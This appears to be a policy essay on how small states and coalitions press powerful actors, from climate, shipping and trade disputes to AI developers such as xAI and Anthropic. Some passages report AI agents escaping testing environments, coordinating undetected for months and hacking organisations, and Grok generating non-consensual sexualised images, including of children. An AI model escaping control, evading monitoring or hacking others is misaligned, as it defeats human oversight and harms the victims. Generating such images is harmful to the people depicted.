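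The court gave its unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025. It held that every state has a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate, rejecting the argument of several large emitters that the climate treaties contained all of their obligations. A government that fails to take appropriate action, for instance by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels, may commit a wrongful act. If so, it may have to stop, and to pay compensation if an injured state can prove that the conduct caused its loss.

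Other courts took up the opinion quickly. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights drew on the opinion in a case about Norwegian oil. It held that governments must assess the emissions from burning a field's output before they approve production, but it found that Norway had not violated the applicants' rights. At the UN climate conference in Brazil the next month, where decisions need consensus, Saudi Arabia and other opponents helped keep the opinion out of the main text.

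Vanuatu went back to the General Assembly with a resolution on putting the opinion into effect. The United States urged other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw it, but the Assembly adopted it by a large majority in May 2026.

No major emitter has clearly cut its emissions because of the opinion, and it is too early to expect that. But the opinion has changed what governments can plausibly argue in court. It will matter most in countries whose courts can order the government to act, and least in the United States and China. Eighteen governments could have published the same legal argument as a joint statement, but judges elsewhere would have had little reason to rely on it.

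### The shipping vote

Majority voting does not always protect weak states. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, gives no country a veto, yet in October 2025 the United States stopped it from adopting a charge on greenhouse gas emissions.

The Marshall Islands and Solomon Islands proposed a levy on ships' emissions in 2021. In April 2025 an IMO committee voted 63 to 16 for a weaker version, under which large ships would pay for emissions above set limits. Pacific islands abstained because they thought it too weak. By October, when governments met in London to decide whether to adopt it, Vanuatu had reluctantly decided to support it.

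A week before the vote, three members of the US cabinet threatened countries that supported the framework with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on officials. Saudi Arabia then proposed postponing the decision for a year, which needed only a simple majority. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. China, which had supported the framework in April, voted to postpone. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, abstained although the European Union wanted to adopt the framework.

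Adoption would have required two-thirds of the votes. If governments that opposed the delay in October had voted for the framework and those that backed the delay had voted against it, it would have received only 46%. Some governments that wanted a delay might still have supported the framework. The threats may not have decided the matter alone, since oil exporters and some shipowners had their own objections. But the shift since April is hard to explain without American pressure.

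When the committee met again in spring 2026, governments neither adopted the framework nor abandoned it, and they planned further talks. IMO rules require at least 16 months between adoption and entry into force, so the framework could no longer take effect in 2027 as planned.

Drezner argues that an organisation reassures members that the others will hold firm, but a vote also gives a powerful state a deadline and a list of governments to threaten. The United States needed only a few dozen governments to agree to wait, and each of them had more to fear from Washington than from the countries it disappointed. A coalition of governments prepared to bear the threats could have charged ships in their own ports, as the EU already does, but it would have covered only part of the world's fleet.

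### The Small Five and the veto

Small groups can also try to change an institution's rules. In 2012 Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland, known as the Small Five, proposed a General Assembly resolution on how the Security Council works. Among other things, they wanted the permanent members to explain their vetoes and consider not using them to block action against genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity.

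The five permanent members all opposed the resolution. Although it was only a recommendation, the UN's chief lawyer then advised that it needed a two-thirds majority of all UN members, the standard for reforming the Council. The Small Five withdrew the resolution on 16 May rather than risk losing, and the group later dissolved.

Liechtenstein, a country of about 40,000 people, returned ten years later with a more modest proposal. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the president of the General Assembly must call a debate within ten working days, and the Assembly invites the Council to submit a report beforehand. The proposal did not ask permanent members to give up anything. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 April 2022. More than 80 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States, Britain and France.

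The proposal's timing helped. Two months earlier, Russia had vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine, which gave Western permanent members a reason to support a measure that would embarrass Russia first. The proposal also made the debate automatic, so no weak state has to risk a great power's anger by requesting it.

The Assembly now holds these debates routinely, but they have not made vetoes rare. In 2024, permanent members blocked more draft resolutions than in any year since the 1980s. Liechtenstein's initiative has changed procedure lastingly without ending the conduct it was meant to discourage. Without the Assembly, the initiative would have been only a public statement by a very small country. The Assembly made a debate obligatory after every future veto, whoever governs Liechtenstein.

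### Antigua's victory over the United States

Trade law should be the best place for a weak state to win, if Hoffman and colleagues are right about enforcement. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 100,000 people, had built an online gambling industry that served American customers. In 2003 it complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that US laws against online betting broke American promises to open the market.

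Antigua won its case at the WTO in 2005. The Appellate Body accepted that the United States could ban online gambling to protect public morals, but only if it treated foreign and domestic companies alike. American law appeared to let domestic companies take bets on horse races over the internet. The United States could have complied by admitting foreign companies or banning domestic ones too. It did neither, and in 2007 a second panel confirmed that it had not complied.

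The WTO cannot fine a government that loses a dispute, but it can authorise the winner to suspend trade benefits equal in value to its losses. This works if the winner buys a lot from the loser. Antigua buys so little from the United States that tariffs would have hurt mainly its own consumers. Arbitrators therefore let it suspend protection for American intellectual property, such as films and software, up to $21 million a year, though Antigua had asked for $3.4 billion.

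Over the 19 years since that award, the total is about $400 million. Antigua has never used the right, even after the WTO gave its final authorisation in 2013. It depends on American tourists and banks, and the United States warned that using the right would discourage investment. Meanwhile, the United States began withdrawing its original promise on gambling, which WTO rules allow if a country compensates those affected. It reached settlements with the EU, Japan and Canada, but not with Antigua.

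Other complainants have done better. In 1997 Costa Rica won a WTO case against American limits on its underwear exports, and the United States let the limits expire a month after the ruling became final. The United States probably gave up little by doing so. Brazil won a case over American cotton subsidies and threatened to retaliate against American goods and patents. In 2010 the United States agreed to pay Brazilian cotton farmers $147 million a year but kept the subsidies, so even a middle power with a credible threat at first got money instead of compliance.

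A WTO ruling establishes which side is right, which removes one excuse for refusing to comply. Whether the loser complies still depends on the bargaining test, which Antigua failed because it had no credible threat, even though the law was on its side.

The system has since weakened. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which require consensus, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear cases. A government that loses a first ruling can now leave the dispute unresolved by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. In response, a small coalition of members, including the EU, China, Canada and Brazil, has agreed to use a substitute appeals procedure among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

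### Dividing the work

Coalitions are usually much faster. The investigators of Flight MH17 were at work within weeks, while ICAO's ruling came almost eleven years after the attack. Coalitions can also choose members with the resolve to continue, whereas the shipping vote exposed every government to pressure, including the nervous ones. But a coalition's claims are easier to dismiss because the accusers choose the evidence and set the terms.

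The clearest reason a coalition may need a standing body is verification. A powerful actor rarely lets its accusers inspect its facilities, but it may admit officials who answer to an organization it belongs to. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, six powers negotiated limits on uranium enrichment and left the inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency, a standing body with trained staff and long experience in the country. When the United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, the inspectors stayed and continued to report that Iran was within the main limits, until Iran began exceeding them in 2019. The agency could verify compliance but had no power to enforce the agreement on either side.

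The agreement also used the Security Council to make the threat of renewed sanctions last. The Council's resolution let any participant bring back the old UN sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany brought the sanctions back this way in September 2025, over Russian and Chinese objections. The negotiators were mostly great powers, and weak states would struggle to obtain such terms. But they can look for other institutions whose procedures continue automatically unless the powerful actor can assemble enough votes to stop them.

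Affected states can use a small coalition and a standing body at different stages of the same dispute. A small group can gather evidence, agree on a precise demand and bring in partners with leverage before it approaches an institution. It then needs to choose that institution carefully, because the General Assembly suits a request for a legal opinion, while a consensus forum such as the one handling autonomous weapons lets the target block the outcome. The UN's new scientific panel on AI might help establish shared facts, but it cannot compel a company to do anything.

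The most useful institution may be an obscure one. The Security Council could not act over MH17 because Russia had a veto, so two affected states used a little-used clause in an aviation treaty. The Soviet Union had joined that treaty in 1970, long before anyone could have known whom the clause would be used against. A coalition can write a better rule after suffering harm, but by then the powerful actor knows what it would be agreeing to and can refuse.

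## What have small groups of states obtained from AI developers so far?

Three South-East Asian governments blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026 and restored access after its makers promised changes. The governments wanted something small and had already imposed a penalty to get it. In September and November, larger groups of governments issued joint statements about the most capable AI models, asking for much more but without threatening any consequences.

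### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit pictures on the site with Grok. Many users also replied to photographs of strangers, asking Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok's account posted the result publicly under the original. Most of the people in these pictures were women, and some were children.

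The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million pictures that Grok posted over eleven days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The New York Times, which counted only sexualised pictures of women, estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million in nine days. Both figures are estimates of the number of pictures, not victims. The campaign group did not examine what users had asked for, so its total may include pictures of people who had agreed to the edit and pictures that were already revealing.

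| Date | What governments did | What X and xAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 January | India gave X 72 hours to report on how it would stop the images; French ministers alerted prosecutors | |
| 3 January | Malaysia's regulator sent a first notice | Musk said X would treat people who made illegal images with Grok as if they had uploaded them |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, demanded an explanation | |
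| 8 January | The European Commission ordered X to keep its records on Grok; Malaysia sent a second notice | |
| 9 January | | X limited Grok's image tools on the social network to paying subscribers |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocked Grok | |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocked Grok | X promised India that it would obey Indian law, according to Indian officials |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation | |
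| 14 January | California's attorney general opened an investigation | X announced new restrictions, some of them country by country |
| 15 January | The Philippines announced that it would block Grok | |
| 16 January | California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images | |
| 21 January | The Philippines said it would restore access | xAI had promised to change the product there |
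| 23 January | Malaysia restored access | X had told the regulator about extra safeguards |
| 26 January | The European Commission opened a formal investigation | |
| 1 February | Indonesia restored access on conditions | X had sent a letter listing its measures |

The three governments acted in parallel rather than as an ad hoc coalition. Each relied on its own law and dealt with the companies separately, and they made no joint demand. All three belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which took no visible part. Malaysia may have followed Indonesia's example, but it also had its own reasons. Its regulator had been writing to the companies for a week and complained that their replies relied on users to report images after the damage was done.

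The blocks were mild. All three countries left X itself accessible, and anyone with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, could still reach Grok.

### Who moved X?

X made its first concession on 9 January, before anyone had imposed a block, by restricting the image tools to subscribers. It was facing demands from India, Malaysia, Britain and the European Union at the time. The British government called the change insulting to victims because it turned the making of unlawful images into a paid service.

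The announcement of 14 January went further. Grok's account would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. X would also stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where the law forbids it, which is an example of divisible compliance.

California, where xAI has its headquarters, began its investigation only hours before the announcement, and X had probably decided on some change before the state's attorney general spoke. At midday in London, when it was still before dawn in California, Prime Minister Keir Starmer had told Parliament that X was acting to comply fully with British law.

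Britain and the EU also had more to threaten X with. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block its service. The EU can fine a large platform up to 6%, and it had already fined X €120 million in December for other breaches. Indonesia and Malaysia could cut off only their own users. In the bargaining test, their threat was certain because they had already carried it out, but it put only a small share of X's business at risk. The worldwide restriction would probably have come without them, though they may have helped by showing that a government could cut off Grok without losing X, which would have made a British block easier to imagine.

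Blocking Grok very probably did win the Philippines a local promise, because no other government was negotiating on Filipinos' behalf. The Philippines announced its block a day after X published its new rules, and its cybercrime agency said X's announcement did not change its plans. Within a week, according to the agency, xAI agreed to remove the image-manipulation tools at issue from the version of Grok it offered there. Similar reasoning applies to the assurances that Malaysia and Indonesia received, and Indonesia said it would block Grok again if X broke its word.

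### Did the restrictions work?

They worked on Grok's public account, which stopped producing such pictures in bulk, but they worked badly elsewhere. Two days after the announcement, the Guardian could still use the separate Grok app to make videos that undressed real women, and could post them on X.

In a larger test, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexualised versions. They often told it that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the days after the announcement and 29 of 43 in late January. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same kind of request.

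The reporters were not in Jakarta or Manila, so we cannot tell from these results what users there could do. The results do show that X's global promise covered one route to the images and left another open. On the four-step scale, the public account reached the step of changed conduct, while the app was barely past the step of a promise. Malaysia and the Philippines relied largely on what the companies told them when they restored access.

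The rivals' refusals may also explain why X gave way. It could block such requests without losing much to competitors that already blocked them. A developer that held back its most capable model would lose more to its competitors.

### The Finnish–Norwegian Call

Later in 2026, governments were alarmed by incidents in which AI systems hacked organisations without any misconduct by users. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, about 700 agents took part, and in September another OpenAI agent breached an Australian national healthcare database. Anthropic, Meta and Google also reported that their AI had hacked other organisations.

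Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their response at the UN on 21 September. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks.
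2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency can inspect only with a government's consent. The Call asks governments only to "explore" an institution, and the two governments whose consent would matter most did not sign it.

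Press counts of the signatories differ, partly because Finland signed twice. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) gives the total at launch as 22 leaders from 20 countries. The list consists of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and leaders or foreign ministers from these countries:

| Region | Countries |
| --- | --- |
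| Nordic and Baltic | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
| Rest of Europe | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates |
| Asia-Pacific | Australia, Singapore |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| North America | Canada |

The Jakarta Post noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. The three governments that had blocked Grok were also missing. By late October, eleven more countries had endorsed the Call, including France, Switzerland, Cyprus and Sierra Leone, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* instead reported 21 countries at first and nine later.

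The group has so many members that it is more like a caucus than the groups of five or eight neighbouring states in earlier cases. Most members face only a risk that everyone shares. Australia has a more specific grievance, the healthcare breach, but the Call does not mention it.

The first demand is also weaker than it sounds. A company can always change its own rules, so only a law can make testing mandatory, and the Call does not ask governments to pass one. It sets no date, and no threshold that outsiders could use to check whether a company had complied. The 30% club's demand for sulphur cuts was far more exact.

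Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects to the whole approach in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argues that society is losing control of companies rather than of a technology, and that these companies can carry on as before during the years it takes to negotiate a global agreement. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they have, including those against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. The Grok case partly supports him, because governments that used existing law got a response within weeks. But most of the Call's signatories are outside the EU and have no comparable law to enforce, and the Call at least gives them a way to take part.

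The governments issued the Call in response to what AI executives had already said. Two weeks earlier, a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Within days, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had joined Musk in calling for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The Call cites executives' warnings as a reason for acting, and Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that those concerns had prompted the initiative. The Call does not ask for a slowdown, so it goes less far on this point than some of the companies it addresses.

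### The October meeting and Singapore's pilot

Stubb and Støre held an online meeting on 28 October to decide what should happen next. CNA reported that 22 countries and the European Commission took part, while Cotidianul, a Romanian newspaper, reported that leaders from 31 countries did. The higher figure may be a count of endorsements rather than attendance, because the 20 original signatories and 11 later ones add up to 31.

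Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most concrete proposal, which was for interested countries to run a small, voluntary pilot for reporting AI incidents. They would first agree on categories of incident and what to record about each, then work out how to exchange the reports securely. His model was aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes.

Wong pointed out that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from the companies that make them. Governments and businesses that use these models also see failures, many of which nobody is required to report. A pilot that collected reports of these failures would not need permission from a developer or the United States, an advantage few other proposals in this field have.

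It would also miss a lot, because a hospital or bank that notices an agent has broken into its network can report the break-in but not what happened inside the developer's testing environment before the agent got out. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that in the Hugging Face case, the agents had coordinated on message boards for months without anyone detecting them. Only OpenAI could have given an early warning, but it did not know about the coordination either.

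Wong did not want to start by building an elaborate international structure, although five weeks earlier he had signed a call to explore one. The two positions are compatible if his proposed pilot comes first and the institution later, but someone has to start the pilot. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that Finland and Norway promised talks among experts but gave no timetable and did not say whether the others had accepted the pilot.

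Some of the Call's supporters have taken its second demand to the EU, a standing body. Before the EU's leaders met to discuss AI in November, Finland and Estonia asked for EU measures for responding to serious AI incidents. Hungary, which was not among the original signatories, had proposed a team of evaluators with security clearance and a network of national contact points for cases in which a developer loses control of a model (Politico saw both documents, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*). The EU could turn either idea into an obligation, which the Call's signatories as a group cannot do.

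So far the Call has barely reached the first step of the scale. The best evidence that it has influenced companies is indirect. In November, nine companies signed a text that mentions the Call approvingly.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty participants on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video. Altman, Amodei and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio took part. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists the US treasury secretary among those present, but the United States did not sign.

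The text published by the Dutch government, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), names nine countries and nine companies as signatories, although some press reports counted six countries and ten companies. The countries are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. At least seven of them had also endorsed the Finnish–Norwegian Call. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The list does not include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Several of the companies that signed are not frontier AI developers, such as Synthesia, which makes video avatars.

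| Subject | What the text promises | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | When, and in how much detail |
| Outside testing | Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who decides when it is appropriate |
| Shutdown | Developers will build ways to shut down models under their control, including in training and internal use | What would oblige them to shut a model down |
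| Publication | Signatories will publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | What counts as sensitive |
| Incidents | Signatories will share information about serious incidents and explore whether a new mechanism would help | Which incidents, and how soon |
| Liability | Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | Whether and when they will legislate |
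| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure and confidential channels for raising concerns | When the channels will open |

The promise on outside testing has a second qualification. Developers will support such testing "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that changes nothing can say it is keeping the promise.

The shutdown promise is the most interesting one because the Paris text explicitly covers internal use. Most earlier commitments concerned models that a company was about to release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing. The Paris text only requires companies to have a means of stopping a model, though. Under the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies were supposed to say in advance when they would stop, and hardly any did so precisely.

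Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observed that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties, and the declaration contains none either. The declaration asks for strict compliance with safety standards, but only those that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, the nearest such authority is the US government, which did not join. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models.

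This puts the Paris Call on the second step of the scale, a promise. It still achieved more than the Finnish–Norwegian Call, because the companies themselves signed it. Macron probably got their signatures by asking for little that they were unwilling to give. Companies whose leaders had just warned about the dangers of their own products also had reasons to sign something, and a text without deadlines was easy to sign.

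### What the UN has done

The UN has moved at about the same pace, with more members and even less contact with the companies. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI, and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to discuss it. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by a vote of 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, but no country could veto the appointments.

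The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, the day of the Finnish–Norwegian launch. The brief covered AI safety and the risk of losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief and the Call together and encouraged experts from AI companies to work with the panel. The panel needs their help because it has no right to demand data or test models. If the companies share little, it will know little more than other outsiders about what happens before a model is released.

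Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reported that Guterres had by then named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality. On 23 November he went further than either group of governments by asking countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. But his term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it, and the secretary-general cannot force governments to meet the deadline.

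None of this has reached even the first step with a company. The panel could still matter later, as the World Court's climate opinion did, by supplying findings that courts and regulators can cite without seeming to take sides.

### How the EU got access to Mythos

The EU had more leverage, with a market of 450 million people and its own AI law, but it still needed months to get access to one model.

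Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April 2026. It was so good at finding software security flaws that the company gave it only to selected institutions, so they could fix the flaws before attackers used them. The EU lobbied to be included. In late May, Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the two sides then argued for months over the type and extent of that access. Meanwhile, the White House restricted foreign access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. It later eased those limits, but foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain.

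On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5. Selected partners had received the model three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. ENISA had already obtained access to OpenAI's models, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

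This counts as changed conduct, the third step, because Anthropic did something it had not been doing. The change was narrow, because testing a model does not give the EU a say in whether or how the company releases it. The cause is also unclear. The Commission's powers to fine makers of general-purpose models took effect in August, a few weeks before the agreement, so the law may have helped. But the White House had also loosened its restrictions by then, and Anthropic had offered access in principle before either happened.

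Britain's experience suggests that states did not need legal power to get access. Its AI Security Institute, a government laboratory that cannot fine anyone, was among the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos. It had spent more than two years building up expert staff and a working relationship with the companies. Yet Business Standard reports that it did not get Mythos 5.1 either, so neither a large market nor a trusted laboratory guaranteed access to the next version. Finland and Estonia drew a related conclusion in their November letter, calling for an independent European capacity to assess the most advanced models.

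### What would count as success by November 2027?

Neither statement set a test for itself, but their wording and the events of 2026 suggest some.

| Evidence that a statement had changed conduct | The situation in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A company delays or alters a release because outside evaluators have not finished or have found a danger | The Paris text lets companies decide when outside testing is appropriate |
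| The public repository opens and includes unfavourable findings about new models from Anthropic and OpenAI | The signatories have only agreed to create it |
| A developer warns foreign governments of a serious incident before the victim or the press reveals it | OpenAI's agents coordinated for months before anyone noticed |
| Evaluators outside the United States receive the newest version of a model at the same time as American ones | ENISA received Mythos 5 three months late and did not receive 5.1 |
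| Singapore's pilot is running, and a developer repairs a model because of a report from it | No government has announced that the pilot will go ahead |

The first of these would be the most convincing, because a delay costs the company money and gives its rivals a chance to gain on it. More publications and meetings would be much less convincing. The last row is the clearest test of the Finnish–Norwegian Call, since its signatories can run a pilot without the developers' cooperation. If they have not started one within a year, they can hardly attribute that to the US government.

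Even if developers do change their practices, the Paris Call may not be the cause. European and Californian law already requires them to assess and report some of the same risks. Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026 under an accord with the White House, so having auditors in January would not be evidence that the Paris Call worked. Google and Meta joined that accord too but did not sign the Paris Call, which allows one comparison. If Anthropic and OpenAI start warning foreign governments about incidents and Google and Meta do not, the Paris Call becomes a more likely explanation. This would not be proof, because companies that were already planning to do more may have been more willing to sign.

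Because the Seoul commitments set a deadline, the companies' publication dates show the summit's influence. The Paris Call has no deadline, so it cannot provide similar evidence until someone adds one. Switzerland is well placed to do that because it supports the Finnish–Norwegian Call and will host the next AI summit.

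## What leverage over frontier AI developers do such states have, and what protects the developers?

A deadline has little effect unless the company faces a penalty for missing it. Governments that host no leading developer can impose several kinds of penalty, but most affect selling a model rather than developing it.

### Deployment and training

A developer trains a model in large data centres, tests it, often uses it internally, and then deploys it to customers. Any government can set conditions for deployment on its own territory, but training and internal use happen mostly in the United States. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the country had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters.

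Control over deployment is enough to deal with some harms, as when Indonesia blocked Grok. But such control does not protect a country from a model that escapes during testing, because that model may never have been on sale there. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that training gives a model its dangerous capabilities, and every product built on the model inherits them.

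Internal use also matters more to the companies than it used to. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi, discusses the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. It concludes that the company's core plan is to have its AI help build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. A coalition that tried to restrict this would be asking for a far bigger concession than making a chatbot safer.

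### The levers

| Lever | Main holders | How fast it acts | How a developer could avoid it | Does it reach training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market access | The EU, Britain, Japan, India | Days for a block, months or years for a regulatory case | Change or withdraw the product locally | Mostly through lost revenue |
| Chipmaking equipment | The Netherlands, Japan | Years, or less if servicing stops | Keep using existing factories and chips | Yes, by limiting future computing power |
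| Chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Months | Draw on stocks and American factories | Yes, in the same way |
| Data-centre sites and power | Gulf and Nordic states, among others | At once for a running site, years for a planned one | Move the work | Yes, for work done there |
| Liability | Any country where the harm occurs | Years | Settle claims, keep few assets there | Sometimes |
| Insurance | Britain, Germany, Switzerland | About a year, when policies renew | Self-insure | Sometimes |
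| Public contracts | Any government that buys AI | At the next tender | Turn down the contract | Rarely |
| Evaluation expertise | Britain, the EU, Singapore and a few others | Weeks, once evaluators have access | Withhold the newest model | Only if access comes before release |

### Market access

States can use market access to change a developer's conduct quickly. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding a privacy notice, an age check and a form with which Europeans could object to the use of their data in training. The regulator clearly caused these changes, but most were local and inexpensive.

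The EU can threaten more, because the European Commission can now fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue in the previous year and order a model off the EU market. Basing the fine on the previous year's revenue makes it a weak threat to a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about $4.6 billion, so the maximum fine would be about $138 million, less than the company took in per day in the third quarter of 2026. From January 2027, when the fine will be based on 2026 revenue, the maximum will exceed $1 billion.

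Excluding a company from the market would hurt it more. The best public figures on where a developer earns its money come from an earlier, confidential version of Anthropic's prospectus. The United States provided nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 sales, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). But Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of its model Claude came from other countries, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). A country can have many users and still have little leverage, because subscriptions brought in only $789 million of the 2025 total, while customers who pay by usage brought in about $3.8 billion.

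These figures allow a rough version of the bargaining test, in which a company complies if its expected loss from refusing, p × s × V, exceeds its cost of complying, C. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about $5.2 billion more than in the second. Suppose that holding back its best model for three months would cost it one quarter's growth, so C is $5.2 billion. Suppose also that the coalition threatens to close its markets for the same three months and that the regional shares are still those of 2025. Finally, assume that the EU provides a third of foreign sales, roughly its share of economic output outside the United States and China.

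| Who closes its market | Share of revenue (s) | Loss if the threat is certain (p = 1) | Expected loss at even odds (p = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The EU | About 12% | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Every country except the United States | About 35% | $5.9 billion | $2.9 billion |

On these assumptions, Anthropic would hold the model back only if every foreign market were certain to close. A longer exclusion would cost it more, and investors who expect worldwide growth might punish it well before the revenue disappeared. But the damage would be smaller than the lost revenue if Anthropic could use the freed computing capacity to serve Americans. The threat would also be more likely to work if meeting the demand cost Anthropic less than a three-month delay.

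Google looks more exposed because its parent company, Alphabet, earned about half of its 2024 revenue outside the United States. But most of that revenue came from advertising, so a government would have to threaten Google's search and advertising business to make the company change its AI models, and that would be a much larger dispute.

Losing foreign sales would not stop training soon either. By Zvi's account, Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. That is more than ten times its foreign revenue for the twelve months to September, if foreign customers still provided about a third of its $35 billion total. But it has also promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing capacity over the coming decade, and it will need growing sales to pay for that.

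### Can a company comply in Europe alone?

Researchers disagree about how far developers can limit compliance to the markets that require it, and Schwab and colleagues summarise both positions. On one view, a developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving Europeans full risk assessments and other customers much less. AI would then differ from data protection, where companies rebuilt their systems to meet European rules and had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. On the other view, companies that sign the EU's code of practice will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market costs too much.

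Both can be right about different demands. A developer can vary documents, age checks and filters on a chatbot's answers by country, but testing whether a model can design a pathogen, or changing its training, covers every copy. A developer can also comply by releasing a model later in Europe or not at all, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a version of its Llama model that could process images. Much of the harm then falls on European customers, which makes a threat to exclude a developer from the market less credible.

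Rules about what a company sells in Europe mostly don't cover a model it uses only inside its American offices. If regulation made release expensive enough, a developer might keep its most capable model for internal use, where foreign governments know least about it.

### Chips, memory and data centres

The supply of chips affects training more directly. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*. This protects it if one designer can't supply enough, but all four rely heavily on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for their advanced chips. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest.

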